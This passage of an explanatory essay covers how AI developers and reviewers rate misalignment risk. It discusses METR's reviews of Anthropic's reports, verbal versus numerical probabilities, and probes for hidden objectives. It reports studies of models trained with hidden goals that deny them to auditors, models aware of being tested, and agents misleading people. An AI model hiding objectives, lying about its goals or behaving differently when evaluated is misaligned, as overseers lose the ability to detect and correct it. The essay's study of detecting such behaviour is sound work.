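| November 2026, automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its later review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model, and won't have it for the next model at the same stage.

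In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of the company's automated tests. None of the 16 thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. As with the 16 prompts in the Llama experiment, a result of zero doesn't exclude a true share of 17%, even if the 16 were a random sample of staff. The survey also measured employees' beliefs about the model rather than its capabilities.

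The October review most clearly distinguished the level of risk from the strength of the evidence for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was "low", mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training were working well. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

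A news story could accurately report either that METR agreed with Anthropic or that it found the evidence inadequate, and each version would give readers a very different impression. The reason for the agreement also matters for later decisions. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. An executive who reused the "low" rating for the next release might be relying on it after the main reason for it no longer applied.

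METR reviewed automated research again in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI-driven research. Anthropic treats crossing this threshold as a sign of possible danger ahead, so the current risk could still be low.

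### Developers who grade their own evidence

Anthropic designs the tests, runs them, chooses the rating and sells the model. That gives it a financial reason to prefer "low" to "medium", though no evidence shows that this has influenced a rating. Its employees also know things that outsiders would struggle to find out. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the first report took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

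Some of the graders are Anthropic's own models. For the February report, Claude Opus 4.5 scored each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or similar behaviour. No environment it graded scored above 18, but Anthropic gave no evidence about how often a score of 18 would be too low. Claude also reviewed the August risk assessment. The review was critical in places and included the concern that the company's training might have fitted the models to its alignment tests.

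Anthropic has also published unflattering information, including the missing filters and the correction to its February rating. Mowshowitz gave it credit for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld. Anthropic could still be disclosing selectively, and outsiders can't easily tell how much is missing.

Outside review reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety framework, has a section on how to choose reviewers and what access to give them. But the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

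METR had much more access in November, but readers could see less of what it found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence, which is better than relying on the developer alone but leaves readers with little to check.

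A single outside grader could apply the same standard to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this in a pilot on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The comparison still depended on the companies taking part and supplying information.

### Anthropic's reasons for using words

Anthropic avoided giving a figure in its discussion of automated research because, it said, the probabilities are hard to assess and its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. A precise number could hide that disagreement. A company can also publish a judgement in words before it has a defensible way to calculate a probability, which may be better than publishing nothing.

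These are reasons not to give a single figure, but they don't explain why the words are undefined. The intelligence agencies' terms each cover a range of probabilities, so analysts who disagree about the exact figure can still use the same word. Anthropic has already done something similar. It said it was prioritising threats that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harms, and explained in a footnote that this could mean an increase of 50% or more. It could define "very low" in the same way, or go further and attach numerical confidence to each claim, as some researchers have proposed for safety cases.

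Definitions would also make it clear when one rating covers two different risks. In February, Anthropic wrote that its rating for sabotage applied both to the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second could be many times the first, and both could still be rated "very low" if that term has no defined upper limit.

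OpenAI's best-known labels, the "high" and "critical" of its safety framework, describe how dangerous a model's capabilities are, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Doubt about a serious hazard was enough to delay the release, so the delay didn't mean that OpenAI had found such capabilities or considered a catastrophe likely. The same model could have "critical" capabilities under OpenAI's system and pose a "low" risk under Anthropic's, so a regulator can't compare the two companies by comparing their labels.

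## Numbers instead of labels

Writers can use a percentage instead of "low" so that readers don't give the word their own meanings. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. Instead of the percentage, they wrote to President John F. Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean good odds and approved the invasion, which failed.

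A percentage would have prevented that misunderstanding. But for AI safety claims, coming up with the percentage may be harder than getting people to read it correctly.

### "Very likely" in the climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a table that defines its likelihood words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow it. They recruited 223 volunteers from a university community, 60% of them students, who read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could open the table with a click, and two more saw a range of percentages printed beside each word.

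| Term | IPCC's definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, 53% of the estimates fell outside the official definitions. The typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Some of the sentences using these terms contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", so a few readers may have misread the sentence rather than misjudged the word. But readers misjudged positive terms too, and a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

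Printing the range lowered the share of estimates outside the definitions to 41%. The improvement was modest, given that readers had the answer in front of them. Definitions that readers had to look up helped less. Among people who could open the table, their lower and upper limits both fell inside the official range 14% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw only words.

Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. The figures here come from Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, and give the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definitions:

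| Term | Definitions in a separate table | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

The printed range helped most with the extreme terms, where it roughly doubled the share of correct readings. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers had put one "very likely" statement at around 70%. Even with the range, most estimates were wrong. In an article by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net, Budescu said that people may have let their own views of the climate influence their answers. An executive who already believes a model is safe could misread a printed probability in the same way.

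Another remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu and his colleagues asked people what the four terms meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to set new boundaries. About 40% of British and Australian estimates matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. An AI company could survey its readers in the same way. But if many readers take "very unlikely" to mean something like one in three, the company could not adopt that meaning for the chance of a disaster, and would have to print its own number.

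N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, saw no need for a change. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. The experiments didn't test negotiators, so he may be right that they understand the reports better than the public does. But the lack of objections is weak evidence for this, because people tend to assume that everyone else understands a word as they do, which Budescu and colleagues call an illusion of communication. Negotiators who understood the terms differently might not have noticed any reason to object.

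Percentages also don't make a vague claim precise. One of the sentences said a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation was very unlikely. Two readers who agree that this means 5% may still disagree about what counts as large, just as the imaginary robotics company and Google's reviewers had different sums in mind for "severe harm".

The IPCC's words stood for probabilities, so printing a probability beside them made sense. A tier for an interpretability finding usually grades the evidence, so "Tier 3" has no corresponding percentage. Duke's experiments on military operations point to the same difficulty, because percentages helped people with the likelihood terms but not with the confidence levels.

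### What forecasts lose when somebody rounds them

Friedman and colleagues studied how much information is lost when an analyst has a number in mind but the report allows only a few categories. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

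The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores

(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens, and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't

so lower scores are better. Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a category and recalculated the scores. With three equal categories, for example, everything above 67% became 83%. They treated this as the equivalent of low, moderate and high confidence, because analysts often use confidence levels as though they were probabilities. A 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election printed a full list of likelihood terms and then used none of them in its main judgements, only confidence levels.

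The table shows how much the average error grew:

| Forecasters | Seven official US intelligence terms | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 18% | 49% |
| "Superforecasters" (top 2%) | 6% | 236% | 562% |

The huge percentage increases in the superforecasters' error need careful reading, because their original errors were so tiny that a small absolute increase becomes a large percentage. Someone who gives 97% to an event that happens has an error of 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 83% raises the error to 0.028, which is 31 times as much but still small. On the median question, rounding to three categories increased the superforecasters' error by 55%.

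For most people, then, using seven well-chosen terms instead of numbers loses almost no accuracy. The official terms have narrow categories at the ends (1–5% and 95–99%), where small differences matter most. Seven equal categories did worse, especially for the superforecasters, whose average error rose by 40%. This is an argument against coarse scales more than against words. The simulation also assumes that every reader converts a term into its midpoint. The IPCC experiments show that they don't, so a real report would probably lose more accuracy than in the simulation.

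The best forecasters could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions. Numeracy and education made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, so a safety team wouldn't need to consist of mathematicians to make such distinctions.

Safety claims, however, often concern probabilities close to zero, where the results are less encouraging. For forecasts of 14% or less, rounding everything to about 7% slightly reduced the typical error for the volunteers as a whole, so their distinctions within that range were of little use, although the superforecasters' were useful. A company that wants to tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.01% risk needs far finer judgement. The volunteers also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the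 question closed, and everyone then learned the answer, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a model had a hidden objective.

### Does admitting a range cost trust?

A company might worry that publishing "between 2% and 15%" would make it look incompetent. Experiments on official statistics suggest that it has little to fear. In the first of five by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 1,122 people read a short text on one of three topics. One version put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Some readers saw only the figure, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the topics, they rated their trust from 1 to 7:

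| Version | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Over four experiments, the vague warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a numerical range. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where some of 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after it. The range had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

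Larger and later studies mostly agree. The Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports the same pattern for Covid-19 statistics among more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. But the reason for the uncertainty may matter. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while the effect of reporting a lack of consensus was slightly negative.

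When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around an unemployment figure, readers noticed the range but didn't see the figure as clearly more or less uncertain. The readers of the IPCC sentences did react to width. Those who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" gave limits 11 points apart, while those who saw the wide official range gave limits 23 points apart. The difference may be that the IPCC readers had to state limits themselves. An executive skimming a safety case is more like the readers of the unemployment figure, and might treat "1% to 40%" much like "9% to 11%".

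These studies also concern figures whose margin of error statisticians can calculate. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that much less is known about uncertainty that is subjective and hard to quantify, which is the main kind in interpretability.

### Seven parts of a safety case

In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to an argument about AI. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users first check that the argument is logically valid and the evidence is adequate. They then assign a probability to each of the lowest-level claims and combine these into a probability for the top-level claim.

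Barrett and colleagues chose a small piece of a cyber safety case. The claim was that if criminals used the AI system for a new type of cyberattack, people would detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three steps support it. Each needs evidence and a reason to think that the evidence is reliable or representative, for which the paper gives made-up probabilities:

| Step | The evidence supports it | The evidence is reliable | Both |
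|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the system offline within 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh part is the assumption that these three steps are enough, at 80%. The argument needs all seven parts. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply:

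0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

Each of the seven has a confidence of at least 60%, yet the overall confidence is 17%. The other method in Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts are 40, 20, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 20 percentage points, which add up to 150. Since a probability can't be negative, the result is zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven parts have the same probability p, the product method requires

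p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

Under the sum of doubts, the seven parts have to share a total doubt of 5%:

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so 1 − p = 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.0071 and p ≈ 0.9929

Either way, each part must be about 99.3% certain. The next table shows how quickly the overall figure falls when the parts are weaker.

| Each of seven parts | Overall, product | Overall, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
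| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |

A complete safety case is much larger. If it had 70 parts, each would need to be 99.93% certain for the whole case to be 95% certain, and even 95% might be too low for a serious danger. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such figures for claims about what people will do in an emergency.

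The method tends to give a more thorough safety case a lower score, because every assumption that a developer writes down adds some doubt. A developer could therefore raise the score by leaving assumptions unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand to compensate, but that brings back the personal judgement that the arithmetic was supposed to control.

Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are better for comparisons than as absolute values. In the example, which uses the paper's invented figures, dispelling a doubt about whether monitoring catches attacks in time would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Dispelling a doubt about whether executives would shut the system down would raise it only to 20%. A safety team can use that comparison to decide what to investigate first, even if nobody trusts the 17% figure.

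### Fifty copies of one language model

Someone still has to supply the probabilities, commonly through the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or futurist. The process stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave most weight to the copies whose answers had changed least.

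As a check, they gave the panel 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters. That is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen. The panel's forecasts were also less extreme than the humans', which can improve calibration without helping anyone make that distinction.

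The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the cyber safety case were to hold up. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although the doubts ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. The panel, itself made up of models, gave only 19% to the doubt that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning (extra training, which testers can use to bring out hidden abilities). It gave similar answers across ten repetitions.

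Barrett and colleagues consider this repeatability a major advantage, because outsiders can rerun the procedure. But copies of one model have the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A newer model might forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, but its copies would have the same problem. The procedure is also too coarse, because it accepts a spread of almost 10 points as consensus, while the calculation depends on distinguishing 99.3% from 98%. For the near future, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from models.

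### Numbers without a track record

A weather forecaster can compare last year's forecasts with last year's weather. Interpretability researchers seldom find out whether a claim about a model's internals was true, so they have little to calibrate against. The amount of checking they would need is daunting. Suppose that they wanted to show, at the usual 95% level, that claims of a certain kind are true at least 99.3% of the time. Even without a single mistake, the number of checked claims n would have to satisfy

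0.993ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 427

If the experts are slightly overconfident about each claim, the error compounds across the argument. If claims they rate at 99.3% are true only 97% of the time, the probability that all parts of a seven-part argument are true falls from 95% to 81%.

Structured expert judgement leaves a record of who estimated what and why, which others can check later, though it doesn't create a track record. Researchers could also practise on questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether another team will reproduce an intervention or whether an account of a circuit will predict a new experiment. The forecasting tournament gives some reason to expect improvement, since training and practice were associated with finer judgement there. But success on such questions wouldn't prove that someone can estimate the chance of a hidden objective.

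Researchers can also practise on planted behaviours, where they know the right answer. A team could plant objectives in a hundred models, leave a hundred others alone, and count how often a tool finds something in each group. These counts would measure the tool's detection and false-alarm rates for objectives like the planted ones. The rates might not hold for naturally arising objectives, which might look different inside the model.

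### False precision

Numbers can also look more reliable than they are. The US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal terms in 2007 by saying that precise ratings would "imply more rigor than we intend". Mechanistic Validity argues similarly for using tiers instead of scores such as 0.73.

Critics had asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in how convinced the analyst feels. Using forecasting tournament data, Friedman and colleagues showed that distinctions nearly that fine made forecasts more accurate, at least for the best forecasters. They didn't show the same for a second digit, so a forecast of 0.73 is hard to defend even from a superforecaster.

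A range is the more honest format when the estimate is rough. If assessors can say only that each of the seven parts is between 95% and 99.5% certain, and the parts are independent, the overall confidence is somewhere between

0.95⁷ ≈ 70% and 0.995⁷ ≈ 97%

An executive who needs 95% would learn that the assessors can't say whether the case meets the standard, which a single figure of 85% would hide. Budescu recommends printing a range with every likelihood word and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example "likely (65%–75%)". Doing this in AI companies' risk reports would remove most of the 300-fold disagreement two readers could have over the same verbal ratings.

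Bloomfield and Rushby suggest moving the probability into the claim where possible, for example as a maximum chance of large losses. The evidence then has to support that probability directly, and a reviewer can ask where it came from.

Some figures from interpretability experiments should come with a range. In the Llama experiment, adding the layer-10 direction produced refusals on 15 of 16 harmless prompts, or 94%, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 99%. Anyone can reproduce the calculation, and the width of the interval shows how small the test was. But the interval covers only the chance involved in choosing 16 prompts, not how the result might change with another prompt collection or another way of computing the direction. In the GPT-2 study, researchers varied such choices, and only 41% of analyses produced the most common claim. Neither the 94% nor the 41% is the probability that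 a claim is true, and a report that includes them should say what each one counts.

### Parts that fail together

The product method assumes that the parts of an argument are independent, but in the cyber example they aren't. The same team and budget might support monitoring, the safety-case update and the shutdown. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but that method doesn't need it. The chance that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of each part's chance of failing, whether or not the failures are independent.

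If an argument needs all seven of its parts and each is 99.3% certain, the whole is between 95% and 99.3% certain. It reaches the upper limit if the parts would only ever fail together. So when the parts share a cause of failure, multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure for the whole.

The opposite happens when several arguments support the same claim and any one of them is enough. This is the main hope for reaching high confidence without near-perfect evidence. If two independent arguments are each 92% likely to hold, the chance that both fail is 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%, which is low enough for one of the parts that must be 99.3% likely to hold. But suppose that two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and that half of this chance comes from a flaw they share. The chance that both fail is then about 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent.

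Barrett and colleagues use a formula that shows when a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when, given the first piece, it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a claim is 80% likely after a probe has succeeded, and an intervention would succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. The intervention has an 86% chance of success overall, so if it succeeds, the claim's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.86, or 88%. If the intervention uses the same direction as the probe and would succeed 95% of the time either way, the probability stays at 80%. Judging the evidence therefore requires knowing what the methods have in common as well as how many there are.

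Bayesian networks can represent these dependencies by assigning probabilities to the links between claims. But they need many more estimates, and experts who can't defend a probability for one claim will find it even harder to defend one for the link between two.

### What an executive should see

Even a good probability is a poor summary on its own. Barrett and colleagues recommend a simple chart, explained in a short text, with at least four ratings: evidence quality, argument quality, degree of scientific agreement and numerical confidence. In their mock-up for the cyber case, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect an executive seeing this to ask why.

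They also want the chart to come with definitions. "Unacceptable risk", for example, could be defined as a probability above a stated level of losing a stated sum of money or number of lives. An assessor could add a signed statement of which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove the assessor wrong. Ideally, executives would also see a curve showing the probability of losses of different sizes, although Barrett and colleagues admit that their analysis couldn't produce one.

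As with GRADE's separate grades, someone could still pass on one rating without the others. Barrett and colleagues didn't test their chart on executives.

A clear chart can also give the false impression that someone has thought the matter through. In their 2026 role-play paper, Barrett and colleagues warn that companies now work under heavy time pressure and increasingly use AI to write safety documents, which can read well even if nobody at the company understands them. They propose requiring the person who signs off to explain the safety case, predict how the system would behave, challenge the argument and revise it when the evidence changes. That person would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters for the decision.

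## One finding, read seven wrong ways

Suppose a company has built a probe for hidden objectives. Its researchers planted objectives in some test models, left others alone, and found that the probe could usually tell the two groups apart. They then run it on a new model the company wants to release, and it detects no hidden objectives. The summary for the chief executive reads "Hidden objectives: none found. Tier 4 of 5."

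The company, the probe and the label are invented, but each misreading below has a precedent in AI safety or another field.

### What "none found" is worth

Say the company's experts put the chance of a hidden objective at 5% before the test, and the probe raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. If its detection rate is d, the suspicion that remains when it raises no alarm is

0.05(1 − d) / (0.05(1 − d) + 0.95 × 0.95)

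The top line is the chance that the model has an objective and the probe misses it. The bottom line adds the chance that a clean model passes. If the probe does raise an alarm, the suspicion becomes

0.05d / (0.05d + 0.95 × 0.05)

| Detection rate | Suspicion after no alarm | Suspicion after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |

"Tier 4" could describe either probe, because Sanchez and Yu set no minimum detection rate for that tier in TRUST. If the company refuses to release any model with more than a 1% chance of a hidden objective, it could release this model based on the 90% probe but not the 60% probe. A probe needs a detection rate of at least about 82% to meet that limit. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that its probe is that good, the company would have to test it on 15 models with planted objectives and catch every one.

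An alarm from the weaker probe would still raise the suspicion from 5% to 39%. That is surely enough to pause a release, even though about three in five such alarms would be false. So the probe can be useful for stopping a release even when it is too weak to justify permitting one.

Real detection rates can change by as much as the gap in the table. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving re-examined a deception probe whose creators had reported that it caught at least 96% of cases with 1% false alarms. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. If suspicion started at 5%, a result with no alarm would lower it to 0.2% on the original figures, which is below the company's limit, but only to 1.4% on the corrected ones, which is above it.

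The choice of threshold matters too. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report a probe that caught 56.8% of cases when they allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. The stricter setting sounds safer. In the company's situation it would leave a suspicion of 4.1% after no alarm, compared with 2.3% at the looser setting. (Both of these probes look for deceptive statements, so the calculations only borrow their error rates.)

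### Misreading the tier itself

"Tier 4 of 5" looks like a danger rating when it appears next to the words "hidden objectives". The chief executive might think the model is close to the most dangerous kind, much as newspaper readers could conclude from IARC's groups that bacon is as bad as smoking.

A high tier can also cause the opposite mistake, by making the remaining danger seem small. Suppose a hidden objective would cost $1 million in a model that answers questions about train times, and $1 billion in one that writes security software. Both models would get the same tier, even though an estimated 2.2% chance of a hidden objective means an expected loss of $22,000 for the first and $22 million for the second.

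An executive could also read a grade for the method as a grade for this particular claim. A Tier 4 from TRUST would mean that the probe had worked in many settings, which wouldn't establish that it worked here. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. Some tools gave accurate clues when the researchers tested them on their own but didn't help the agent find the behaviour. The agent used these tools too little, couldn't tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a hypothesis.

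Joshi and colleagues would call the summary a mismatch between the quantity someone asked for and the quantity the experiment identified. The chief executive asked whether the model has a hidden objective, but the researchers measured whether its activations crossed a cutoff on the prompts they chose.

Suppose a second team tries an experimental tool on the same model, and it does raise an alarm. Because the tool is new, the alarm gets a "Tier 1" label. An executive comparing the two findings will probably trust the one with the higher tier and dismiss the alarm. Commentators made a similar mistake when they took uncertain evidence about masks, rated under GRADE, as proof that masks don't work.

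Suppose the experimental tool catches only 30% of hidden objectives and raises false alarms on 10% of clean models. An alarm is then three times as likely from a model with a hidden objective as from a clean one. If the two tools' errors are independent, the alarm raises the probability of a hidden objective to 6.2%, from 2.2% after the 60% probe found nothing. That is higher than the company's initial estimate of 5%, so the Tier 1 alarm outweighs the Tier 4 negative result.

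People can make the same mistake with the words "none found", whatever the grade. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of objective to look for may not use the test that would reveal it. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), AI judges looked for hidden intentions in models' output. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of them and Mistral Medium 3 missed 40%. Judges built for one known category looked more reliable, but according to the paper, their results overstate how well they would do in a real audit, where nobody supplies the categories in advance.

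Finally, a hurried reader may take "4 of 5" to mean "80% sure". That would leave a 20% chance of a hidden objective, about nine times the correct figure for the 60% probe and 36 times the figure for the 90% probe. For someone who began with a suspicion of 50%, 20% would be too low, because they should still be at 30% after the weaker probe finds nothing.

The precedent is the October 2002 U.S. intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, which used "high confidence" without defining it. Printing a confidence tier beside a yes-or-no finding mixes confidence with likelihood, which Intelligence Community Directive 203 treats separately.

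### Misusing it in a decision

Six months later the company releases an updated model that can use tools, and someone copies "Tier 4 of 5" into the new safety case. The imaginary robotics company in the role-play similarly tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for its own coding agent.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show in *Telling FIBS* that a result may not even carry over to a different kind of customer. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers who asked about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny having this goal. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally. The team then asked the model about the goal and ran their probe on its answers, with the threshold set for 2% false alarms. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the denials to free customers.

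That second figure equals the false alarm rate, so a negative result from the probe would provide no information. Someone who began with a 5% estimate that the model had a hidden goal would still be at 5%, compared with 0.3% after a negative result in the enterprise test. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, and that this persona might not "believe" it has the goal. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who tested the model as a free customer would have received a negative result from a model with a hidden goal.

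Differences in training can also affect how much interpretability tools help. In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations.

The company might also adopt a rule that any model with a finding on hidden objectives labeled Tier 4 or better may be released, much as California's Proposition 65 turned an IARC listing into a warning requirement.

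Such rules can be reasonable. Barrett and colleagues point to the standards ISO 26262, for car electronics, and DO-178C, for aircraft software. These define how much assurance work each level of risk requires, so following one can support a claim about probability. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so each developer decides how much assurance is enough.

A sensible limit depends on the stakes. If releasing a sound model gains B and releasing one with a hidden objective loses L, and holding it back is worth nothing either way, the company should release it only if the suspicion p satisfies

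p < B / (B + L)

A 1% limit therefore fits when the loss would be 99 times the gain. If the loss were only 20 times the gain, the limit would be 4.8% and even the 60% probe would be good enough. If it were 1,000 times the gain, the limit would be 0.1% and neither probe would be good enough. A fixed tier can't reflect this ratio. Barez and colleagues add that the link from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested, and they advise using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

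People tend to combine the grades of different layers as though they were independent. The calculation that required 99.3% certainty in each of seven parts of a safety case made the same assumption. Suppose the company builds another Tier 4 probe, also with a 60% detection rate and 5% false alarms, and it too finds nothing. If the two probes err independently, the suspicion falls from 2.2% to 0.9%, below the 1% limit. But if the second probe catches only a fifth of the objectives that the first one missed, the suspicion falls only to 1.8%, which is still above the limit.

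Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and in one in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions in which they might fail. Two probes trained on the same test models would share an obvious weakness.

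### Where the precedents don't carry over

Medical researchers and epidemiologists can observe outcomes, such as whether trial patients recover and how many tumours cancer registries record, so a grade that was too generous may eventually look wrong. Researchers who study hidden objectives have few outcomes to check their grades against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention incidents from 2026 in which AI agents tried to mislead people. These may eventually provide better test cases, but misleading someone during a task is weaker evidence than a confirmed hidden objective.

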